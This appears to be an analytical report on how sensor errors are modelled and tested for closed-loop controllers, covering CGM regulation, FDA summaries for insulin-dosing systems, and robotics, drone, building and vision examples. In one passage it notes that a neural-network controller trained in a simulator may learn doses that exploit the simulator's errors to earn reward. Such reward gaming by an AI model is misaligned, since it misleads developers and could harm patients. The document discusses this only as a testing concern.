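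This difference arises because the rule sorts readings by what the CGM shows, so a false low counts in the lowest range while a missed low counts among the many normal readings. For example, a true glucose of 60 that reads 90 counts toward the 1% of readings between 70 and 180 that are allowed to be wrong by more than 40%. If 2% of the readings in that range were really lows, nearly half of those lows could have errors that large. For automated dosing, a missed low is more dangerous than a false one because the controller keeps giving insulin. The sensor's label must describe accuracy separately for blood glucose below 54 and from 54 to 70 mg/dL, but the rule sets no minimum accuracy for those ranges.

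The limits constrain the timing of errors even less. If a company shuffled all the paired readings in time, every limit except those on the trend would give the same result. Errors that change every five minutes therefore count the same as errors that last a week.

The trend limits exclude some fast noise, but how much depends on the interval used to calculate the trend, which the rule does not specify. If true glucose is falling at 2 mg/dL per minute and the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 8.7 mg/dL, two readings taken five minutes apart show a rise of more than 1 mg/dL per minute about 11% of the time. For readings 15 minutes apart, the usual spacing of blood samples in the G6 study, this happens only about once in 8,000 comparisons. The G6's correlated noise would almost never produce such a rise over either interval. A constant offset cancels out when one reading is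 subtracted from another, so the trend limits cannot detect it.

A product whose errors cluster in a few sensors could fail on the confidence interval if the company's calculation accounts for the clustering. Suppose 100 sensors provide 100 readings each, and 88% of the readings are within 20% of blood glucose. Treating all 10,000 readings as independent gives a lower bound of about 87.5%, which passes. But if each sensor's readings are either all within the limit or all outside it, there are only 100 independent results, and the lower bound is about 82.7%, which fails. The regulation does not state which calculation to use.

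There is no numerical limit for gaps either. The CGM's maker has to show that the CGM does not have "clinically significant gaps" that would prevent connected devices from working as intended, and the label has to describe how often gaps occur and how long they last. Whether a gap is significant depends on the controller, which the CGM's maker may never have tested.

### Limits from simple noise

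Medical researchers have also used simple random noise to decide how accurate a glucose device should be. Boyd and Bruns (2001), in *Quality Specifications for Glucose Meters*, studied the fingerstick meters that people use to choose an insulin dose. They generated true glucose values at random and turned each into a meter reading,

$$y = x\,(1 + b + cz), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1),$$

where $b$ is the meter's bias and $c$ the size of its random error, both as fractions of true glucose. They then counted how often a dosing rule gave a different dose for the reading than for the true value. For the intended dose to come out 95% of the time, bias and random error both had to be below 1 or 2%, depending on the rule and the glucose level.

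That sounds extremely strict, but a simple case gives much the same answer. Suppose the dose changes at every 50 mg/dL, and true glucose is equally likely to be anywhere within a step. With an unbiased Gaussian error of standard deviation $s$, small compared with the step, the share of readings that land in the wrong step is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{s}{50}.$$

At $s = 10$ mg/dL, that is 16%. Reducing it to 5% requires an $s$ of about 3 mg/dL, which is 1.6% of a glucose level of 200 mg/dL.

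Independent noise suits this problem because each fingerstick leads to one decision, and the simulation counts wrong decisions without following their effect on later glucose. Whether the next reading has the same error therefore makes no difference. A limit derived this way cannot be transferred to a CGM in a closed loop, where a 5% bias affects every dose for ten days while most of a 5% random error averages out. Even for meters, the method counts a dose that is one step wrong as an error whether or not it would harm anyone.

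### The Omnipod 5 file

The FDA publishes a summary of its reasons for clearing each controller. These summaries are much shorter than the companies' submissions, so a company may have run tests that the summary doesn't mention.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Insulet's Omnipod 5 system relies on trials in people. Thirty-six participants used the system for two weeks, and then 240 used it for 13 weeks, all with the Dexcom G6. In the longer trial, average time in range rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children and from 64.7% to 73.9% in adolescents and adults. Three people had low glucose severe enough to need help from someone else, but the FDA reports that neither automated dosing nor a malfunction caused these events. One child developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids from lack of insulin, probably because the infusion site failed.

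Time in range is calculated from CGM readings, so a shared offset in the sensors could have distorted it. The trial also measured HbA1c, a laboratory blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. HbA1c fell by 0.71 percentage points in children and 0.38 in the older group. This is good evidence that average glucose fell, although HbA1c cannot reveal a brief episode of low glucose that the sensor missed.

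The trial was also too small to find rare sensor faults. The results for the individual glucose targets cover about 21,400 days of use, or roughly 2,140 ten-day sensors. A defect that affects one sensor in 10,000 would have only a 19% chance of appearing. Even if no sensor defect caused harm during the trial, the 3/n rule would still allow a rate as high as about one harmful sensor in 700. The FDA concluded that the trial could not adequately compare rates of severe lows and ketoacidosis, and said it would order another study after the product went on sale.

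The summary describes one protection against dropout, a limited mode that starts after 20 minutes without CGM data and delivers no more than the preprogrammed insulin rate. The most common gaps in the G6 gap study were longer than 20 minutes, so ordinary gaps would often trigger this mode. The trial included any such gaps that occurred naturally, but the summary does not separately report glucose during them.

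People are warned not to use the controller while taking hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and sickle cell disease, because the drug may make the CGM read too high and the controller may then give too much insulin. The same warning applies to the two Loop products below. The controller doesn't have to recognise the false readings, so the protection depends on the person knowing about the warning and following it.

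The file lists ISO 14971, the general standard for managing medical device risks, but contains no separate account of the hazard analysis and reports no tests on virtual patients. FDA (2025) cleared a newer version of the algorithm on 3 December 2025, again under the controller rule.

### The two Loop files

Tidepool Loop began as an open-source program that people with diabetes built and ran themselves. Tidepool, a nonprofit, turned it into a product, which FDA (2023) cleared on 23 January 2023. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Tidepool Loop*, relies on an observational study of people who used the home-built version. Only 175 of the 872 new and existing users fitted the intended population, meaning they were at least six years old and kept their settings within the product's permitted ranges at least 90% of the time.

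Average time in range in this group rose from 62% at the start to 70% over the first six months. The rate of severe lows fell from 192 per 100 person-years in the three months before the study to 42 during the first six months. People may be more likely to change treatment after a bad period, and some of them would have improved anyway. Without a control group, the study cannot separate that improvement from the effect of Loop. The FDA again noted that the study was too small to assess safety events. It added that most participants were white and had high incomes and many years of education, and that few were adolescents.

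The Tidepool summary covers hazards in more detail than the Omnipod summary. It describes an analysis that identified foreseeable hazards, traced each to a design control and showed that the control worked. The analysis included the risks of connecting software, a phone, a sensor and a pump from different makers. The summary does not list the individual hazards, so a reader cannot tell whether a week-long sensor offset was among them.

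Tidepool can also add new compatible sensors and pumps without another 510(k), if it follows test protocols that the FDA reviewed in advance. The protocols cover software, cybersecurity, connections between devices, human factors, labels and training. This suits a product meant to work with several devices. But two sensors that both meet the accuracy limits can still differ in their drift, delay and gaps, as the fitted models show, and each difference could affect the doses, so a good protocol for adding a sensor would include closed-loop tests with errors measured on that sensor.

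Tidepool built tools for this kind of work. The list of documents for the FDA on its website includes a plan for assessing Loop's decisions "under iCGM constraints", a paper on the assumptions behind a sensor simulator and an analysis of risks during use. The quoted phrase suggests virtual sensors that meet the regulation's limits rather than ones fitted to a single product. Such sensors have the advantage of representing any cleared CGM, but the limits contain little about timing, so whoever builds the simulator has to decide how long errors last.

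The simulator's code is also public. Tidepool describes it as a program for supporting the FDA risk analysis. It includes a folder of risk scenarios and another of exploratory tests of sensitivity to CGM errors. The list of unfinished work includes integrating the CGM sensor and its scenarios, and seeding the random draws, which is necessary for paired runs. The FDA's summary for Tidepool Loop includes no results from the simulator, so the simulator's role in the decision is unclear.

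DEKA Loop, from DEKA Research and Development, is Tidepool's algorithm rewritten in another programming language and moved from a phone to a pump. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for this product, DEKA relied on Tidepool's study instead of running a new clinical trial of glucose control, and used software tests to show that the two versions behave alike. DEKA's comparison of the two, which Innolitics reproduces, lists the Dexcom G6 as the compatible sensor for both.

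DEKA compared individual parts of the program, then gave both versions 25 fixed sets of inputs and checked their calculations. It then connected both to a simulated patient for 15 scenarios of 24 hours, which included meals, exercise, a biased CGM and a lost CGM signal. Agreement, based on the percentage difference between the two glucose curves, was between 99.76% and 100%. Finally, DEKA generated about a million random days, and the two versions gave numerically or clinically equivalent results on 99.76% of them.

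The remaining 0.24% amounts to about 2,400 days. DEKA reviewed all of them and attributed the differences to rounding, which sometimes pushed a value across a fixed threshold in the algorithm or the simulator and made the two runs diverge. Sensor errors are far larger than rounding errors, so these thresholds would also be good places to look for sensitivity to CGM errors.

These tests are a good check of whether the two versions give the same doses, but they are not evidence that Loop is safe with a faulty sensor. If a CGM reads 30% too high and both versions give the same excessive dose, the result is still perfect agreement. One-day runs also cannot show the effect of an offset over a sensor's full life. When the FDA cleared DEKA Loop in March 2024, Tidepool Loop was not yet on sale, so Tidepool's follow-up study had not begun. The uncertainty in Tidepool's clinical evidence therefore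 also applied to DEKA Loop, and the FDA planned to order a follow-up study of DEKA Loop too.

### What a simulated patient may replace

For DEKA Loop, simulation helped replace a second clinical trial because the question was whether two programs were equivalent. In the best-known precedent, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control before human testing. The full simulator had 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and models of CGM errors and insulin pumps. Developers could use it to discard controllers that performed badly before testing them on people.

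The FDA did not accept the simulator as a substitute for trials in people. A controller that does well on virtual patients may still fail in real ones, because the simulator's equations represent sleep, illness and exercise poorly or not at all. The acceptance also does not cover every program with the same name, so a researcher who changes the sensor model, adds faults or uses the open Python version has to justify doing so separately.

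The FDA issued its current guidance on simulation, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, in November 2023. It draws on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Both start from the context of use, which means the specific question a simulation is meant to answer and its role in the decision. A model that is good enough for one context of use may be inadequate for another.

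Model risk determines how much evidence a developer needs to support the simulation. It combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. A mistake in the model wastes time if the developer uses virtual sensors only to choose which faults to try on a laboratory bench, but it could kill someone if virtual sensors are the main evidence that a rare sensor offset will not cause severely low blood sugar.

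Applied to the claim that a particular controller is safe with a particular CGM, the framework would look roughly like this:

| Step | Example for a controller and the Dexcom G6 |
|---|---|
| Context of use | Estimate how often one version of the controller causes a severe low in adults with the offsets, noise and gaps measured on G6 sensors |
| Model risk | High, if the trial is too small to measure that rate directly |
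| Verification: does the program solve its equations correctly? | Halve the time step and check that results stay the same; insert a fault of size zero and check that nothing changes |
| Validation: does the model match reality? | Compare virtual sensors with real ones kept out of the fit, and virtual patients with recorded responses to insulin |
| Applicability: does the validation cover this use? | Check that the recordings include low glucose, the end of a sensor's life and doses like those the controller gives |

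Verification would catch the swapped signs in the G6 noise coefficients mentioned earlier, but not a loss of G6 accuracy in a situation nobody recorded.

The sensor model and the patient model have to be validated both separately and together, because the delay between blood and tissue may be counted twice even when each model matches its own data. Validation should also compare the features that affect closed-loop control, such as how long errors last.

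Applicability is the hardest step for a learned controller. Developers usually check virtual patients against recordings in which people or conventional algorithms chose the insulin doses. A neural network may dose in a pattern that none of those recordings contains, and the simulator's equations may be wrong for that pattern. A network trained in the same simulator may have learned to exploit such errors, since doses that work only in the simulator still earn a high reward. Testing the network in a second simulator, built by other people from other data, would give some protection.

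The developer should also check how wrong the model could be before the decision changes. Suppose the simulation predicts one severe low per 5,000 sensors and the developer has set a limit of one per 2,000. The true rate would reach the limit if it were 2.5 times the estimate. An error of that size is quite possible when large offsets are estimated from a few dozen sensors. Recordings from more real sensors would reduce the error, but more simulated patients would not.

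The guidance concerns models based on physical or physiological principles. The UVA/Padova equations and the delay in a CGM model fit that description. Autoregressive noise is a statistical description of past readings, and a generator learned directly from recordings contains even less physiology. A company could still organise its evidence as the guidance describes, but it should discuss with the FDA beforehand what the agency would accept for the noise model or the learned generator.

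### Fallback modes

Other standards apply to devices that measure a patient's body and adjust treatment automatically, such as machines that control anaesthesia or breathing. IEC 60601-1-10, published in 2007 and amended in 2013 and 2020, is the international standard for developing such controllers. The FDA's September 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, covers the same subject. Both treat the patient, sensor, controller and delivery device as one system, which is closer to a closed-loop sensor test than the separate accuracy limits for a CGM.

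An important part of both is the fallback mode, a safer state that the device enters when it can no longer control treatment properly. The limited mode in Omnipod 5 is one example. A developer can test it by removing readings at different glucose levels and after different doses. The test should also cover the return to automatic control, because the first reading after a gap may be far from the last one before it.

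A fallback mode works only for faults that the device detects. Missing readings are easy to detect, a stuck reading takes longer, and a constant offset may leave no sign. A test report should therefore give the detection rate, the delay, and the harm before detection for each fault. For offsets that the controller cannot detect, the developer has to show that normal dosing remains safe or ask the user for regular fingersticks. If a sensor reads 30% too high and true glucose is 92 mg/dL, the sensor and fingerstick readings would differ by about 28 mg/dL. This is more than three times the standard deviation of the G6's noise, so one fingerstick would have a good chance of exposing the fault.

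## What carries over to robots, vehicles and buildings

Developers of controllers for robots, cars and buildings can follow the insulin researchers' procedure. They can record a sensor next to a more accurate instrument, fit an error model, run the controller in closed loop with that model, and state the context of use. They cannot reuse the G6's numbers, because its noise coefficients apply only to readings five minutes apart and its delay comes partly from the fluid under the skin.

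The accuracy limits don't transfer either. For a room thermometer at 20 °C, a 15% limit would allow an error of 3 degrees in Celsius but 44 in Kelvin. Time in range has no good counterpart in driving, because a car that keeps a safe distance for 99.9% of a 17-minute trip can still crash in the remaining second.

The same error can also be long for one controller and short for another. An error that lasts half an hour spans 36,000 decisions of a gripper that acts 20 times a second, but only two decisions of a building controller that acts every 15 minutes. Testers therefore have to compare an error's duration with the speed of the system it affects.

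### Five conditions

Five things make the glucose case workable. A CGM reports a single number, a laboratory can measure the true value, and thousands of people wear the same product. The UVA/Padova simulator has an accepted role in development, and clinicians largely agree on which outcomes matter. Other fields meet these conditions only in part:

| Condition | Robot arm | Car camera | Building |
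|---|---|---|---|
| A single number | Yes for the angle or torque of a joint; six numbers for an object's position and orientation | No | Yes, but with many sensors |
| A reference instrument | Test bench for torque, motion capture for position | Lidar or surveyed distances for objects; nothing for the image itself | A calibrated instrument next to the sensor |
| A stable product | Standard motors, but many one-off hands and grippers | Stable hardware, frequent software changes | Sensors of mixed makes and ages |
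| An accepted simulator | Several in wide use; contact is hard to simulate | Several in wide use; realistic images and rare events are hard | Several in wide use; people's behaviour is hard |
| An agreed outcome | Task success, which each study defines for itself | Collisions, which are rare | Comfort and energy use, which conflict |

The simulators in the table are common research tools, but that doesn't make them credible for a particular safety claim.

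The camera differs most from the glucose case. Even a small image of 192 by 108 pixels contains 20,736 values. Describing how the errors in every pair of pixels vary together would take about 215 million numbers, while the G6 model has eight parameters per sensor.

Developers can avoid this by measuring errors after the perception software has processed the image. The distance to the car ahead is then a single number that can be compared with a reference from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A missed car counts as dropout. But this error model describes the camera and the software together, so it may need a new fit after each software update. The errors also depend on the scene, since a dark car at night is harder to detect than a white one at noon.

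In a building, it is hard to decide what counts as the true temperature. Comparing the wall sensor with a reference thermometer next to it measures the sensor's own error. Comparing it with a thermometer at a desk also includes the difference between the air at the wall and the air around people, much as comparing a glucose sensor with a blood sample includes the difference between tissue and blood glucose. The desk comparison is more useful for testing comfort, but the measured error changes when someone moves the furniture.

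### A gripper calibrated on a test bench

Work on a robot gripper comes closest to the glucose procedure. In *Simple Torque-Observation Alignment*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to pick up objects without a camera or touch sensors. The gripper has three fingers with three motors each, and the policy infers contact from the turning force, or torque, in the joints. The real gripper estimates torque by multiplying the current in each motor by a constant from the manufacturer's datasheet.

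To check the torque constant, the researchers connected a test motor to a second motor that resisted it, with a torque sensor in between, and fitted a straight line to torque against current. The datasheet value gave torques 38% too high for the motors at the base of the fingers and 7.8% too high for the other joints. These are gain errors like those of a CGM, and they distort the balance between joints.

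The Gaussian noise used in training was sized to match the scatter around each line, with standard deviations of 0.0098 and 0.0023 newton-metres. The policy received the change in torque from one step to the next, instead of the torque itself, to remove constant offsets. An insulin controller could not rely on changes alone, because it has to keep glucose near a particular level.

The researchers then tested five versions on the real gripper, each with ten attempts on each of nine objects:

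| Torque constant | Signal given to the policy | Noise in training | Real-world success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Torque | Yes | 10.0% |
| Measured | Torque | Yes | 26.7% |
| Datasheet | Change in torque | Yes | 55.6% |
| Measured | Change in torque | No | 62.2% |
| Measured | Change in torque | Yes | 100% |

All three policies behind these five versions succeeded every time in simulation, so the simulation did not reveal the failures. A test with the measured gain errors might have revealed them. Kim and colleagues used their measurements to correct the readings and train the policy, but did not build a simulated test from them.

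The rise from 62.2% to 100% supports training with noise, but it doesn't show that measuring the noise was worthwhile. To show that, the researchers would have needed to train another policy with noise of an arbitrary size. They also drew the noise independently at each step, although scatter around a line doesn't show whether errors are correlated over time. Part of the scatter may come from the torque sensor or a slight curve in the relationship between current and torque.

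Taking the difference between two readings also increases the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and removes the steady load on each finger from the policy's input. The calibration covers two types of motor rather than each of the nine motors, and the researchers say it still needs checking across units and temperatures. The CGM equivalent would be a model of a typical sensor that leaves out the variation between sensors.

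### Motion sensors at rest

Engineers have long fitted error models to gyroscopes and accelerometers, the motion sensors in phones, aircraft and robots. A gyroscope measures how fast something is turning. When it lies still on a table, the true rate is constant, so engineers can study its noise without an expensive reference instrument.

The usual method is the Allan variance, which the physicist David Allan developed in the 1960s for atomic clocks. An engineer records the resting gyroscope for several hours, divides the recording into windows of length $\tau$ and averages the readings in each window. The Allan variance is half the mean squared difference between neighbouring averages:

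$$\sigma^2(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\langle(\bar\omega_{i+1} - \bar\omega_i)^2\right\rangle,$$

where $\bar\omega_i$ is the average rate in window $i$. The engineer repeats this for windows from a fraction of a second to an hour or more. In short windows, fast noise causes most of the difference, and it averages out as the windows get longer. In long windows, slow changes in the sensor's offset take over, and the difference grows again. A common model of the resulting curve is

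$$\sigma^2(\tau) = \frac{N^2}{\tau} + \frac{2\ln 2}{\pi}B^2 + \frac{K^2\tau}{3}.$$

$N$ describes the fast noise, $K$ the random walk of the offset, and $B$ the flat part of the curve between them. The standard deviation alone would combine all three. To simulate readings at intervals of $\Delta t$, a program adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of $N/\sqrt{\Delta t}$ to each reading and moves the offset by a random step with a standard deviation of $K\sqrt{\Delta t}$. To reproduce the flat part, the program also adds a slowly varying error, which engineers often approximate with autoregressive noise.

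Suppose a gyroscope has an $N$ of 0.005 degrees per square root of a second and takes 100 readings a second. The noise in each reading then has a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees per second. When the readings are added up over ten minutes to find the direction, this noise typically causes an error of 0.12 degrees. A constant offset of 0.01 degrees per second, a fifth of that standard deviation, causes an error of 6 degrees.

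The Allan variance can't detect that constant offset, because subtracting one average from the next cancels the offset. It can't detect a wrong gain either, so engineers also put the sensor on a turntable that rotates at known speeds. A recording on a quiet table also leaves out vibration and most temperature changes. Measuring slow drift requires long recordings. Even ten hours of data contain only ten one-hour windows, so the uncertainty in $\sigma$ for one-hour windows is about 24%.

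Engineers mostly use these parameters to design filters that combine motion sensor readings with satellite positions, but they can also use them to generate errors for testing a learned controller. The method depends on keeping the true value constant, which nobody can do with glucose in a living person or the view from a moving car.

### Losing track of an object

A controller can also fail because its perception software loses the object completely. In *Play2Perfect* (Lum, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), a robot hand assembles parts while a program estimates their position and orientation from camera images. Training in simulation included noise of 1 cm and 5 degrees in these estimates, as well as delays. In further simulations, the policies tolerated more noise than they had been trained with.

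On the real robot, 18 of 60 trials failed. The tracking program lost the part entirely in four, time ran out in six, and the hand dropped the part in eight. Smaller tracking errors may have contributed to the 14 timeouts and drops, but Lum and colleagues could not tell because they had no reference measurement of the part's true position. There were other possible causes, such as the real fixture being taped to foam, which let it shift when the hand pressed on it, while the simulated fixture never moved.

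Increasing the noise in simulation would not reproduce what happens when the tracker loses the part. In a realistic test, the simulated tracker would have to report an old or unrelated position for some time, and be more likely to start doing so when fingers hide the part. Another structured error occurs in the screwing task, where the rectangular leg looks similar after a quarter turn. The tracker can therefore be wrong by 90 degrees, which is 18 times the noise used in training, and the policy may then turn the leg the wrong way.

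Losses would probably be more common with ordinary parts than the four seen in 60 trials. The researchers had tripled the size of the beam parts and the length of the leg, mainly because the hand hid the smaller versions from the camera. They also put coloured tape on the sides of the leg to help the tracker tell them apart.

*Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* shows what happens when a drone's position estimate drifts without any obvious failure. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fly around obstacles using depth images and an estimate of the drone's own position. They blurred the simulated depth images because, in their experience, blur came closest to the real camera's errors outdoors, especially at the edges of objects, but they give no figures for how well it matched. For position, they used 2% random noise.

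All 18 flights that relied on cameras and motion sensors for position counted as successful because the drone's own position estimate was within 1 metre of the goal. By tape measure, the drone stopped an average of 2.27 metres from the goal. The researchers made two flights for each of nine combinations of obstacles and starting position, and the average measured distance was more than 1 metre for every combination. At least nine of the 18 flights would therefore have failed if success had been judged by tape measure.

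Scoring the drone by its own estimate is the same mistake as computing time in range from a faulty CGM. In six more flights with satellite positioning, the average distance fell to 0.81 metres.

### Sensors that read zero or stay constant

Other robotics tests insert faults without measuring how often they occur. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, an early example, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) trained policies to move five simulated bodies. They then changed one number in each policy's input by adding Gaussian noise, setting it to zero or holding it at five. They compared the policies with a controller that moves the joints in a fixed rhythm and has no sensors.

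The learned policies got worse under noise and sensor failure, while the fixed rhythm naturally did not. One policy, trained with the SAC algorithm, handled noise on a sensor much better if it had been trained with noise on that sensor. Raffin and colleagues concluded that it had learned to ignore the sensor, which was not essential for walking.

A controller can therefore pass a noise test by no longer using the reading. This does little harm if the reading was unnecessary, but an insulin controller that ignored its CGM could not respond to low blood glucose. Testers can check for this by changing the true value and seeing whether the controller responds, as Malili later did with robot arms. They can also test a controller without the sensor to find out how much the sensor contributes.

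The simple controller also transferred better to a real four-legged robot. It walked at 0.55 metres per second in simulation and 0.36 in reality, while the SAC policy slowed from 0.81 to 0.04. Raffin and colleagues attribute the SAC policy's slowdown to rapid, jerky commands, so it isn't evidence about sensor faults.

Robots often have several sensors for related quantities, which can help with faults. Baioumy, Hartemink and colleagues (2022), in *Beta Residuals*, describe a conventional controller for a robot with two joint sensors and a camera. It estimates each sensor's precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors, and gives less weight to imprecise sensors. In the simplest case, after $n$ readings that are all wrong by $e$, the expected precision is

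$$\frac{a + n/2}{b + ne^2/2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe the initial belief. As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/e^2$. A joint sensor that always reads 2 degrees too high therefore gets the same weight as one with random noise of 2 degrees. The controller relies on it less but doesn't subtract the offset, so this protection depends on another sensor being right.

### Faults in a cooled building

In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) compared independent faults with faults that last several minutes. They simulated buildings with one and four zones in California in August. A learned controller set the cooling every 15 minutes to keep the temperature between 19 and 24 °C at low cost. To simulate a fault, they replaced the reading with a random value between 10 and 40 °C.

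They also built a fault-tolerant version. It predicts the current temperature from the last 20 one-minute readings, then chooses between the prediction and the sensor reading. Its training included independent faults but no lasting ones.

Longer faults did more harm in the published results, but they also made more readings wrong. If a fault starts with a probability of 10% each minute and lasts five minutes, between 36% and 41% of readings are wrong, depending on whether faults can overlap. A fairer comparison is with independent faults in 40% of readings:

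| Share of time outside the comfort range | No faults | Independent faults, 40% of readings | Five-minute faults, 36–41% of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller, one zone | 0.08% | 3.59% | 4.17% |
| Standard controller, average of four zones | 0.7% | 22.2% | 29.3% |
| Fault-tolerant version, one zone | 0.15% | 0.20% | 1.87% |
| Fault-tolerant version, average of four zones | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8.8% |

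The standard controller uses only the current reading and makes decisions 15 minutes apart, so a five-minute fault cannot affect two of them. The fault's duration should therefore matter little, and the gap between 22.2% and 29.3% needs another explanation, such as chance. The fault-tolerant version depends on recent readings, and its time outside the comfort range rose about tenfold. It had learned to cope with scattered errors but had much more difficulty with consecutive ones.

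Neither kind of fault resembles those Xu and colleagues describe as common. They cite a finding that sensor bias and drift account for more than a quarter of faults in one widely used type of ventilation unit, but did not test either. The 2026 smart-building study described earlier included drift, but its author also assumed the size of the drift.

The choice of outcome also matters, because a test that scored only energy would have counted faults in the cooling results as an improvement. With independent faults in 80% of readings, energy cost in the four-zone building fell by 27% under the standard controller, because the controller often failed to cool the rooms.

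### Synthetic and natural changes to images

Researchers often add noise, blur or artificial weather to existing camera images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to such synthetic changes often gave little or no robustness to natural ones.

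Their main point was that a better classifier usually does better on every test, which can look like robustness. Suppose one classifier falls from 80% to 75% accuracy on changed images, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore measured

$$\rho = \text{acc}_2 - \beta(\text{acc}_1),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard images, $\text{acc}_2$ accuracy on the changed ones, and $\beta(\text{acc}_1)$ the accuracy on changed images that ordinary classifiers with the same standard accuracy achieve. A positive $\rho$ means that the classifier does better than its general quality would predict.

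Even a positive $\rho$ doesn't guarantee a useful gain. On one set of video frames, classifiers trained against adversarial changes had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 percentage points. But in a comparison using one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on the changed frames by an average of 8.5 points. Training on more varied data was the only method that improved robustness to several natural changes, and it didn't always work.

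More recent evidence is more favourable to synthetic tests. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied programs that label each pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They compared scores under 15 synthetic changes with scores on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average synthetic score correlated with the real one at 0.76, which they consider strong enough for synthetic changes to serve as a substitute.

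The correlations for individual conditions varied much more. Performance on synthetic snow had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on real snow, but the correlation was only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between changed brightness and real night scenes. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the artificial images resemble the real condition.

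Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores, so differences in the programs' general quality could explain much of the result. If the synthetic and real scores each correlated at 0.87 with performance on clear images, and had no other connection, they would still correlate at about 0.76 with each other. The team's finding is therefore compatible with the one from 2020. Synthetic changes may help a developer choose between programs, but the developer can't tell from a correlation how often the chosen one will fail in fog.

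The ranking can also depend on how strong the image change is. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that alters images gradually, found that the ranking of classifiers changed across seven levels of contrast alteration. An average over all levels hides these changes in ranking. Developers should test at the strengths they expect on the road, which again requires measurements.

The program doesn't steer anything in any of these image tests. Missing a pedestrian in one frame may not matter if the program finds them in the next, but missing them for two seconds could be fatal. Accuracy per image can be the same in both cases.

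### Camera and lidar failures in driving

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit with many of the faults that a driving test would need. Its 94 programs alter recorded data, with 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. They cover hardware, calibration and software faults, as well as weather and combinations of causes. Each program has four levels of severity and can affect several frames in a row, which resembles a lasting fault more closely than fresh noise in every frame does.

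The programs imitate the symptoms of faults, such as dead pixels or a weak laser, but the researchers did not measure failing hardware. A tester can use the programs to estimate how often a given fault causes harm, but risk also depends on how often each fault occurs, and that figure has to come from elsewhere. Public driving data offers little help because, as Possenti and colleagues report, collections of difficult driving conditions focus on weather and contain few internal hardware, calibration or software faults.

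The researchers cite studies of how temperature shifts the calibration of automotive lidar and radar. The idea of fitting statistical models to driving sensors is several years old. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a 2018 paper that used autoregressive models and a 2019 paper that used generative neural networks. But there is no public record of how often cameras and lidars fail in ordinary use, how long the failures last and which ones occur together. Manufacturers could estimate some of this from repair records and hours driven, although a fault that clears before the car reaches a workshop may leave no trace.

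### The case for broad random variation

Because little data exists, many robotics researchers use domain randomization, which means varying conditions such as sensor errors, friction, weight and delays over wide ranges during training. Its main advantage is that it may cover faults nobody has measured. A model fitted to recordings includes only the errors that occurred in them, so it can miss a rare defect. A wide range of offsets could include that defect, and would not become outdated with every new version of the sensor.

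If training had varied the gripper's torque constant by 50% in either direction, it would have included the 38% error without any test bench. Synthetic variation can help with natural images too. *CNS-Bench* reports that further training a classifier on equal parts synthetic and ordinary images improved its results on real images with changed conditions and hardly affected its accuracy on the standard ones.

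Dutta and colleagues also provide evidence for the approach. They varied a drone's simulated weight by only 10%, yet the policy flew a real drone about ten times as heavy as the simulated one. But they also rewarded smooth flight and let the drone's own software turn speed commands into motor power. Their comparisons removed some rewards and training stages but never the random variation, so it is unclear how much the variation contributed.

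Varying sensor errors widely during training helps only with the kinds of error included. Independent noise of any size will almost never produce a week-long offset or a tracker that follows the wrong object. Wide variation can also make a controller too cautious or teach it to ignore a useful sensor. Malili's noise-trained robots and the cancer controller trained with PSA errors both did worse when their readings were accurate.

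The number of varied parameters also matters. If a developer varies eight sensor parameters independently, each over twice its real range, only one simulated sensor in 256 has all eight within the real ranges, and even that one may combine them in a way no real sensor does. A network may still learn something useful from the other 255, but the developer would learn little about the product from the average score across all the simulated sensors. Developers can avoid this conflict by training with wide variation and testing with measured errors, then adding a separate test with offsets and faults beyond anything in the recordings.
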